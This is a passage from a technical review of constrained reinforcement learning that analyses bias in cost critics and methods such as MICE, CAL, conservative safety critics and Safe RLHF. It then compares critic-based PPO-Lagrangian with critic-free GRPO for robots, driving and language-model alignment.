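The policy update still favors actions with lower predicted costs. Suppose the policy chooses each of the two actions half the time, and PPO raises the probability of the one with the lower predicted cost to 0.6, where clipping stops the increase. The predicted cost after the update is then 1.95 on average, while the true cost is still 2. This bias is a fifth of what it would be if the policy always chose the action with the lower prediction, and the next batch has new actions and new noise.

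A second kind of selection affects which states the policy visits. If the critic underestimates the cost of a region, the policy is more likely to move there, so states with underestimated costs become overrepresented among those it visits. But these visits supply the data that correct the error. Overestimates can last longer because the policy avoids the regions where they occur.

Several other causes could produce the same curves:

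- The critic may lag behind the policy. It then predicts too little while the policy is becoming more dangerous and too much while the policy is becoming safer.
- Bootstrapping spreads early errors. If a critic starts at zero and costs arrive steadily, the first GAE target is only 17% of the true value at the usual settings. Even with a perfect fit to every batch, the critic is still 40% too low after five batches and 11% too low after twelve.
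- Costly states may be scarce. With one collision per 100 episodes, 82% of 20-episode batches contain none. A critic fitted to the latest batch is then usually too low and occasionally far too high. A penalty on the critic's weights also pulls predictions towards zero.

The comparison might also mix units, because Gao and colleagues normalise the environment's costs in their implementation and the paper does not describe converting the predictions back first.

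Their measurements show that the predictions were too low, but they can't tell these causes apart. Bootstrapping is a weak explanation if the bias lasts for hundreds of batches, and it drops out almost completely if the "returns" that their algorithm lists as critic targets are Monte Carlo totals. A few further runs would separate the rest:

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
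|---|---|---|
| Policy selects underestimated costs | Train with λ fixed at 0, so that cost does not affect the policy | Bias disappears |
| Critic lags behind the policy | Compare the bias with the trend in measured cost | Sign changes when the cost starts to fall |
| Bootstrapping | Train the critic on Monte Carlo targets | Early bias disappears |
| Too few costly states | Freeze the policy and enlarge the batches | Bias shrinks only with the larger batches |
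| Weight penalty | Remove the penalty | Bias shrinks, for positive rewards as well as costs |

Checking the reward critic in the same way would be especially informative. Selection should make its predictions too high, because the policy is trained to favor high rewards, while slow learning and weight penalties should make positive predictions too low.

The average bias is also a poor measure of the effect on an on-policy update. If V_C is too low by 5 in every state and the discount factor is 0.99, each TD error changes by 5 − 0.99 × 5 = 0.05. This shift is the same for every action, so it does not change the average policy gradient. The overall level of the predictions does matter for methods such as SAC-Lagrangian, which use them to update λ.

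### MICE: adding cost near remembered hazards

Gao and colleagues correct the bias with Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE). The method adds an artificial "intrinsic" cost in states that resemble recent unsafe ones:

1. The program stores the states from the previous iteration that had a positive cost. A fixed random projection first compresses each state to fewer numbers.
2. For every new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes a similarity ξ/(l² + ξ) to each, where l is the distance and ξ = 0.001.
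3. The intrinsic cost is the square root of the summed similarities. Before normalisation, it is 3.2 if all ten neighbours match exactly, 0.95 if they are at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 at a distance of 1.
4. The program multiplies the intrinsic cost by a factor β and adds it to the real cost before computing the cost advantages.

β changes during training. The program compares the critic's prediction with the discounted cost it measured in the sampled episodes. If the prediction is too low, β rises, and if it is too high, β falls. With c_I for the intrinsic cost, α for the step size and n for the number of updates, the rule is:

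β ← max( γⁿ(β − α × (predicted − measured)/c_I), 0 )

The factor γⁿ makes the correction fade. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500. The convergence proof depends on this because the critic can approach the real cost only if the correction goes to zero. The proof also assumes a finite problem and a table of values instead of a network.

A second theorem bounds the cost after one policy update. It subtracts the expected intrinsic cost from CPO's bound, but the remaining error term is very large. With the paper's KL limit of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this term equals 1,400 times the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. If that advantage is 0.1, the bound exceeds the cost limit by up to 140, so it gives no practical assurance when the limit is 25.

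The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, with six seeds and 10 million steps each. The policy and critics had the usual two tanh layers of 64 units, with learning rates of 0.0003. Gao and colleagues report that MICE had fewer violations than PID Lagrangian, Sauté RL and two other methods, with similar or better reward and a bias close to zero. On the speed-limited tasks, it stayed within the limit of 25 throughout training.

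Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered reward, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. This is good evidence that simply raising the cost estimate is not enough, but weaker evidence that bias correction explains the improvement. The intrinsic cost rises as the robot approaches a hazard, so it also acts like reward shaping and gives the policy an earlier, smoother signal than a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the hazard's edge. A constant gives no information about distance. A fairer control would add the same distance-based cost without adjusting β to the measured bias.

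Another comparison used twin critics, which are two separately trained cost networks. The program uses the higher of their two predictions, whereas TD3 uses the lower of two reward predictions. On the Point and Car robots' Goal tasks, the twin critics reduced the underestimation of cost but did not remove it, and MICE's bias was closer to zero. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks. Scarce data would explain it equally well, since two critics trained on the same accident-free batch would both underestimate cost.

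The memory has a similar weakness because, as the paper describes it, it holds only unsafe states from the previous iteration. If that batch contained no collision, the memory is empty and the intrinsic cost is zero, although this is when the critic is most likely to stop predicting high costs for unsafe states. A longer memory would help with rare events but require more distance calculations. At the cost limit of the running example, comparing 500 stored states with 20,000 new ones already requires ten million distances per batch.

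### Why caution has opposite signs

A policy exploits reward predictions that are too high and cost predictions that are too low. A cautious design should therefore bias reward predictions downwards and cost predictions upwards.

The clearest version of this comes from offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to find out what happens. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train the two critics with nearly the same loss:

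L_R = 2B(Q_R) + G(Q_R)

L_C = 2B(Q_C) − G(Q_C)

B measures how badly the predictions violate the one-step recursion on the recorded data. G is the average prediction for the policy's own actions minus the average prediction for the recorded actions. Suppose the dataset shows a robot braking in front of a hazard, and the policy wants to swerve instead. Minimising +G lowers the predicted reward of swerving relative to braking. Minimising −G raises its predicted cost. Both changes discourage an action for which there is no evidence. (The paper's first algorithm listing prints a plus sign for both critics, but its equations and its practical version have the minus sign for cost.)

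A deliberately high cost estimate can move the multiplier λ in the wrong direction, because whether λ should rise or fall depends on whether the true cost is above the limit. Hong and colleagues therefore train another cost critic without G and use it only to update λ. PPO-Lagrangian needs no extra critic for this because it updates λ from measured episode costs.

Using opposite signs did not guarantee safe policies. In tests on simulated robots with offline data, the algorithm's average cost was 2.3 to 3.5 times the limit on four tasks, though it stayed within the limit on a running task with the Ant robot.

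This kind of caution has no effect on purely on-policy data, because the recorded actions come from the current policy and the two averages in G are therefore equal in expectation. It also can't be used with V_R and V_C, because it needs critics that take the action as an input.

With a single penalised critic, lowering the estimate of V_R − λV_C is cautious about both reward and cost. Separate critics let a designer choose how cautious to be about each, but being cautious then requires lowering the reward estimate and raising the cost estimate. If the cost critic takes the minimum of two networks, as the reward critic does, it predicts lower costs and makes the agent less cautious about them.

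### Caution from disagreement: CAL

Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, raises the cost estimate only where several critics disagree. It trains E cost critics that differ in their initial weights, and then uses:

Q_upper = mean of the E predictions + k × their standard deviation

If six critics predict 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.26. Adding k standard deviations to the mean gives an upper estimate of 2.13 for k = 0.5 and 2.52 for k = 2. The policy and λ both use this upper estimate. Each critic's training target uses only that critic's prediction for the next step, so the added margin does not build up through bootstrapping. For reward, CAL uses the lower of two critics' predictions.

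CAL is off-policy and builds on SAC. It has four cost critics for the running tasks and six for Safety Gym, each with two layers of 256 units. The learning rate is 0.0005 for the cost critics and 0.0003 for the policy and the reward critics. A quadratic penalty on the predicted violation damps oscillations, which should let the policy settle in one region. More data from that region should then bring the critics' predictions closer together.

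The ablations support both parts. With k = 0, CAL had many more violations and never reached a safe policy on two tasks in which a robot presses buttons among obstacles. Raising k lowered the cost, but raising it too far also lowered the reward. Without the quadratic penalty, performance fluctuated widely. The number of critics mattered less, though going from two to eight generally reduced the cost, most clearly on the hardest of three tasks.

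In the main comparison, which used six seeds, CAL needed 100,000 to 500,000 steps to match the reward of the best on-policy methods, which trained for 5 million. None of them met the limit on every task. Wu and colleagues also ran CAL for four weeks on an advertising platform, where the constraint was each advertiser's target return. CAL produced the highest payments every week. Its violation rate was slightly higher than that of the best competing method in the first two weeks, but it was the lowest in the last two, at about 18% and 17%.

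Disagreement among the critics cannot reveal a danger that is missing from the stored data. If the data contain no collision, all six critics may predict a cost near zero, and the upper estimate will then be near zero too. CAL's own results include a milder case. On one of the button tasks, the upper estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to sparse costs.

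An on-policy version, which none of these works tests, could train several V_C networks on each batch. Six critics of the default size have only about 49,000 parameters in total. The caution added for disagreement between critics would affect the policy only where that disagreement differs between states, because an equal increase in predicted cost everywhere cancels out of the advantages.

### The price of too much caution

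*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of a catastrophic failure. The critic's loss contains the same kind of −G term, computed on a buffer of stored data. Before each step, the program samples up to 100 actions from the policy until the critic rates one as safe enough. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. The lowest of many noisy predictions tends to be too low, and the deliberate overestimation helps offset this. In five simulated robot domains, the method reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

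Overestimating the cost lowers reward when the program updates λ from the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 125% of the true cost and the limit is 25, the policy settles at a true cost of 20 and leaves a fifth of its budget unused. Updating λ from measured costs prevents most of this drop in reward.

Overestimation can also weaken the gradient that steers the policy away from danger if it shrinks the differences between predictions. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.9 beside a hazard and 0.3 further away. Adding 0.1 to both preserves the difference of 0.6, but adding 0.7 to both and capping the results at 1 makes them equal, so the critic's predictions no longer show which way is safer.

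*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Uncertain Safety Critic, which is designed to avoid this flattening. For each stored state and action, the program estimates a value u, which measures how strongly that example would change the critic's parameters. A large u means that the critic has little similar data. The weight on the cautious part of the loss is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. At u = 1 the weight is 0.69, or 1.39 in a costly state, and at u = 0.1 it is 0.10. After each critic update, the program picks the most uncertain examples, interpolates their costs from nearby examples with confident predictions, and trains the critic on the interpolated costs.

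Minimising the loss as printed lowers the predicted cost of randomly drawn actions and raises that of the recorded action. This is the reverse of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' loss and of the caution the text describes. The sign may be a misprint, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the published code.

The experiments used DDPG, an off-policy algorithm. Each cell gives the average reward and then the average cost:

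| Task | Cost limit | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
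| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The Uncertain Safety Critic earned the highest reward of the three critics on four tasks and had the lowest cost on three, but it met the cost limit on only two. The headline reduction of about 40% in violations matches the result on CarButton1, which is relative to DDPG without a safety critic. Many of the differences between critics are smaller than the reported standard deviations, which range from 1.3 to 2.0 for cost on CarGoal2.

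Contrary to the usual account of overestimation, the conservative critic led to higher cost than the plain critic on four of the six tasks and higher reward on four. On CarButton2, it raised both considerably.

Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' cost maps with the true one on CarGoal2. The mean squared error of the cost gradients was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for theirs. The conservative critic was still the best at separating safe from unsafe areas, with a contrast error of 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the plain critic and 0.08 for theirs. It also beat the plain critic on this task in both reward and cost, despite its worse gradients. More accurate gradients are a reasonable goal, but this comparison doesn't show that they determine how well the policy performs.

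The policy update can also be made more cautious. *SHAPO* (2026) computes the policy gradient at slightly altered policy parameters, chosen to account for uncertainty about the policy, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. Adding this technique to several on-policy algorithms improved the trade-off between safety and reward and made episodes with extreme costs less common. In the paper's ablations, applying the technique to the policy mattered more for safe exploration than applying it to the critic.

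## Reward and cost critics in language-model training

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this is a sequential decision problem. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, each new token is an action, and the episode ends when the answer does. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used this view to train a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements of a model's answers as the training signal.

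Safe RLHF first trains a reward model to score how helpful an answer is and a cost model to score how harmful it is, and then trains a critic for each score. It needs the two models because no simulator can compute helpfulness or harm, whereas a robot simulator can compute reward and cost directly.

### Two scoring models

Paid annotators first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm such as violence and privacy violations. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

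The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. For each pair of answers, its loss is:

−log sigmoid( R(better) − R(worse) )

Only the difference between the scores matters here, so adding 5 to every score would not change the loss. But the cost model needs a meaningful zero because training compares its average score with a limit. Dai and colleagues therefore add a second term for every answer, −log sigmoid(s × C), where C is the cost score and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. This term pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it.

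On test data, the cost model classified 95.6% of answers correctly in the first of three training rounds and about 85% in the other two. The cost critic learns to predict the cost model's score rather than actual harm, so it inherits these mistakes.

The constraint limits the average score, so very safe answers can offset a harmful one. Three answers at −4 and one at +10 average −0.5, which meets a limit of 0. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require a score of at most 0 for every answer, but considered this too hard to achieve with reinforcement learning.

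### A value at every token

The scoring models judge only complete answers, so the scores for reward and cost are zero at every token except the last. The critics predict the final score from each point in the answer. Without discounting, the TD error of the cost critic before the last token is simply the change in its prediction:

δₜ = V_C(sₜ₊₁) − V_C(sₜ)

In one of the paper's examples, the model trained in the first round refuses to answer a question about murder weapons, but then describes some. Suppose the cost critic predicts 1 after the prompt, −2 after the refusal and 4 after the description. The TD errors then add up to −3 over the refusal and +6 over the description, so the cost term encourages the refusal and discourages the description. A single score for the whole answer would penalize both parts equally.

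This precision depends on the critic. With λ_GAE = 0.95 and no discounting, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of only 0.6%, so the final score affects the advantage estimates for early tokens in a long answer almost entirely through the critic's predictions. A discount factor of 0.99 would also shrink the target at the start of a 300-token answer to 5% of the final score. Because answers always end, a factor of 1 is practical, and it removes the mismatch between a discounted critic and an undiscounted limit.

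Each token also carries a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. Let kₜ be the log of the policy's probability for the token divided by the reference model's. Dai and colleagues split the penalty between the two signals:

r̂ₜ = rₜ − (β/2)kₜ

ĉₜ = cₜ + (β/2)kₜ

The combined signal is then:

(r̂ₜ − λĉₜ)/(1 + λ) = (rₜ − λcₜ)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)kₜ

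The penalty keeps the same strength whatever λ is. If all of it were in the reward, a rising λ would weaken it. Because part of the penalty is in the cost, the cost critic predicts future drift as well as harm. The update of λ avoids this problem by using a running average of the cost model's scores.

PPO then combines the two advantages as it does for robots. However, the cost loss printed in the paper clips on the wrong side. If the probability ratio of a costly token has risen above 1.1, the gradient that should push it back down is zero, and the cost term does not limit how far the ratio falls. Applying the clipped loss to the combined advantage instead would fix this.

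### Starting points and settings

The reward and cost models start from LLaMA-7B, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The paper does not specify how the critics are initialized. A third-party copy of the training script from PKU-Alignment, the team's open-source project, initializes the reward critic from the reward model and the cost critic from the cost model by default. The copy's settings differ from the paper's, and whoever posted it may have changed some of them.

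| Setting | Paper, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Third-party script copy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.00000965 | 0.00001 |
| Learning rate of both critics | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| Critic weight decay | 0.1 | 0 |
| Value clipping | not given | 5.0 |
| PPO clip value | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cost limit | 0 / −3 / −3 | 0 |
| Starting λ | 1 / 0.5 / 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate of λ | 0.01 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.1 |
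| Upper limit on λ | not given | 5 |

A critic that starts as a scoring model already predicts well at the end of an answer, but it may predict poorly in the middle because the scoring model was trained only on complete answers. The critics' nominal learning rate is about half the policy's, as in the robot experiments by Tessler and colleagues, whereas under timescale separation critics usually learn faster than the policy. Value clipping at 5.0 should rarely matter, because a prediction can still move further in one refit than the distance between the paper's two cost limits.

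The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive. With α as its learning rate and d as the cost limit:

λ ← λ × exp( αλ(J_C − d) )

For small steps, λ changes by about αλ²(J_C − d). With α = 0.04 and an average score 2 above the limit, λ rises by about 0.08 from a value of 1, but by only 0.0008 from a value of 0.1. The penalty may therefore return very slowly after a long safe period. From a value of 5, one update would raise λ to about 7.5, which is a good reason to set an upper limit on λ.

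### The memory cost of two critics

The cost critic for a simulated robot has about 8,000 parameters. In Safe RLHF, the scoring models are as large as the policy, and so are critics initialized from them. Training then requires keeping six models of about 7 billion parameters each in memory: the policy, the reference model, two scoring models and two critics.

A frozen model takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. A model in training takes about 112 GB in a common mixed-precision setup, which needs 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and Adam's running averages. These figures give the following estimates, without the memory for intermediate results:

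| Setup | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, reward only | policy, critic | 2 | 252 GB |
| PPO with two full critics | policy, two critics | 3 | 378 GB |
| PPO with one mostly frozen critic network | policy, small critic additions | 4 | about 170 GB |
| No critic | policy | 3 | 154 GB |

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for having to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy. Safe RLHF also trains a reward critic and a cost critic.

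The third row of the table follows a design in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026). For a driving task, the paper's PPO version uses one critic network with a separate linear head for the reward and for each constraint. The critic is trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. At this scale, sharing a network between reward and cost saves far more than it does for robots, and most of the memory advantage of having no critic disappears.

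### Results in 2023 and later methods

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of data collection and training, starting from Alpaca-7B. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that human labelers marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges also rated the final model's answers more helpful, by 364 Elo points.

The Safe RLHF paper also compares its method with models trained on the reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the middle weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. This supports an adaptive multiplier λ, but the experiment does not test whether two critics do better than one with the same λ.

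Several later methods estimate reward and cost values separately. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. It computes separate GAE advantages for reward and cost, which implies a critic for each, and keeps the 1 + λ divisor and the running average of cost scores. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also keeps separate advantages with learned baselines, but replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the batch's average cost exceeds the limit. The policy therefore gets no cost gradient until the average crosses the limit, when the full penalty applies, which could make it oscillate around the limit. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still describes a reward critic and a cost critic as the usual choice for safe actor-critic methods.

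Other methods change the constraint or avoid reinforcement learning. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO trains the policy by supervised learning, so it needs no critics. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

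*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses a critic with two heads. One predicts whether an unfinished answer will end up safe, and the other predicts its future cost. If the predicted probability of safety is at most 0.5, the method replaces the predicted cost with a fixed penalty. The critic trains on answers from a frozen base model, so its targets stay fixed, unlike those of a critic in PPO.

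### Comparing answers instead of training a critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt. For G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a PPO critic is often as large as the policy, and that GRPO saves the critic's memory but introduces noise that shrinks only with the square root of G. Generating four times as many answers therefore halves the noise but takes four times as long.

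*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) applied GRPO to several objectives, including safety, by adding their scores with fixed weights. A constrained version needs an adaptive multiplier, λ, but GRPO's usual standardisation can cancel it. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows this for a model that answers questions about images. On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer gives harmful help. Subtracting the penalty λp gives 1 − (1 + λ)p, and standardising this removes the factor (1 + λ), so λ has no effect.

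Suppose four answers have p = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At λ = 0, their rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the standardised advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. At λ = 4, the rewards are 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, but the advantages are exactly the same. In Han's experiments with this design, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7. The final policy gave harmful answers to 10.2% of adversarial test prompts, compared with 8.9% without a constraint.

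The cancellation is exact here because reward and cost measure the same thing. When they differ, standardising the sum still distorts the effect of λ, but by an amount that depends on the group. Girgis and colleagues show this in a grid world with lava, where even a penalty weight of 0.01 made the agent avoid lava almost completely. This is probably because the agent earns a reward only at the goal. If every attempt in a group fails, only the cost varies, and standardisation scales it up to unit variance whatever its weight.

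Girgis and colleagues solve this by standardising reward and cost separately and applying the multipliers afterwards. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same approach to train robot policies that take images and written instructions, with reward and cost estimates based on a learned simulator. Neither method has a critic. Han tested both separate standardisation and unscaled advantages, and λ could affect the policy in either case.

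Removing the critic does not remove errors in the cost score. Han's scorer overstated the rate of refusals to harmless prompts by 0.16. To meet the limit of 0.10, the policy would have needed a true refusal rate of −0.06, which is impossible, so the multiplier for refusals kept rising and pushed the policy away from refusing. In runs with separately standardised advantages, harmful answers fell from 7.6% to 4.8%, averaged over three seeds, after Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled answers. Safe RLHF could have the same problem, since it also updates its multiplier λ from the cost model's average.

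### When every answer in a group is safe

Suppose a prompt asks for something risky and the policy writes four safe answers, each with a cost of 0. Every cost equals the group mean, so the standard deviation is also 0, and programs usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. Every answer then has a cost advantage of 0, and the group provides no cost signal. The same happens if all four answers are harmful and have a cost of 1 each. Those answers do raise λ, but λ multiplies their cost advantages, which are still 0.

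A learned critic can supply a baseline from other prompts. If similar prompts led to harmful answers 30% of the time, V_C might be 0.3 after the prompt. Each of the four safe answers has an overall cost advantage of −0.3. At λ = 2, this adds 0.2 to the combined advantage and makes all four answers more likely. If all four answers were harmful, each would have a cost advantage of +0.7.

The cost critic V_C can also give tokens in the same answer different cost advantages when every answer is safe. If one answer starts to give dangerous instructions and then refuses, V_C might rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and then fall to 0. The opening gets a cost advantage of +0.4 and the refusal gets −0.7, while GRPO gives zero to both.

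These numbers overstate the gain, because a baseline reduces noise but doesn't change the average gradient. If a policy is harmful 30% of the time on this prompt, all four answers are safe in only 24% of groups. Nearly all the other groups contain both safe and harmful answers, which GRPO can compare. If the policy is never harmful on this prompt, an accurate critic predicts 0 and gives no cost signal either.

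Groups without a cost signal become much more common when violations are rare. At a violation rate of 1%, 96% of groups of four and 85% of groups of 16 contain no violation. A critic can still use these groups, but it has few harmful examples to learn from. With an accurate baseline of 0.01, each safe answer also changes the policy only slightly.

Han deals with this by selecting prompts to which the untrained model gave both harmful and harmless answers in four attempts. Of 598 harmful candidates, 130 qualified, and training used 120 of them. This gives more useful comparisons at the start, but the limit then applies to unusually difficult prompts, and many groups may contain only safe answers as the policy improves.

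Costs on a continuous scale create the opposite problem, because standardising can magnify tiny differences between safe answers. If four safe answers have harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, standardising turns them into cost advantages of −1 and +1. These are as large as in a group with two safe and two harmful answers, even though the differences may be noise. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be only −0.005 and +0.005.

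### Direct comparisons with PPO-Lagrangian

Girgis and colleagues compared their constrained GRPO with PPO-Lagrangian on a driving benchmark and on school mathematics problems. In the driving task, a 3-billion-parameter model plans a car's path for the next four seconds. The constraints require the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and keep to the correct driving direction, each in 99% of scenes. PPO-Lagrangian used the shared critic network described above and trained it for 200 steps before changing the policy. Constrained GRPO compared 16 paths for each scene.

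| Driving result | PPO-Lagrangian, real scenes | Constrained GRPO, real scenes | PPO-Lagrangian, synthetic scenes | Constrained GRPO, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.536 | 0.516 |
| No at-fault collision | 98.6% | 95.7% | 89.5% | 85.3% |
| Stayed on drivable area | 89.1% | 92.8% | 81.2% | 83.0% |
| Progress along the route | 0.721 | 0.796 | 0.767 | 0.863 |

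The critic-based policy caused fewer collisions in both settings but made less progress. PPO-Lagrangian had the higher overall score on the synthetic scenes, where the car starts slightly out of position and has to correct its course. Neither method met all three limits on the test scenes.

In the mathematics experiment, the reward favoured short answers. The constraints covered correctness, the required format and whether the answer was a whole number. The format had to be right 99% of the time, and the answer had to be correct 75%, 90% or 95% of the time, depending on model size.

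| Model size and method | Correct | Right format | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 88.6% | 347 |
| 1.5 billion, constrained GRPO | 71.2% | 95.3% | 293 |
| 3 billion, PPO-Lagrangian | 64.2% | 75.9% | 753 |
| 3 billion, constrained GRPO | 80.2% | 98.7% | 350 |
| 7 billion, PPO-Lagrangian | 89.1% | 98.0% | 328 |
| 7 billion, constrained GRPO | 88.7% | 98.9% | 257 |

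GRPO was clearly better than PPO-Lagrangian for the two smaller models. For the largest, the two were practically tied on correctness, though GRPO's answers were shorter. The PPO-Lagrangian result at 3 billion parameters looks unusual, because that model used the right format less often than the smaller one and wrote answers more than twice as long. Poor tuning or an unlucky run could explain this just as well as the critic could, and the paper doesn't report the spread between runs for either benchmark.

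Switching from PPO to GRPO also changes how the advantages are scaled and whether they differ between tokens. A closer test would change only the baseline and keep the number of answers per prompt and the advantage scaling the same. It would also need to measure memory and training time, since Girgis and colleagues give only one figure for all their driving runs, nearly 20 hours on eight A100 processors.
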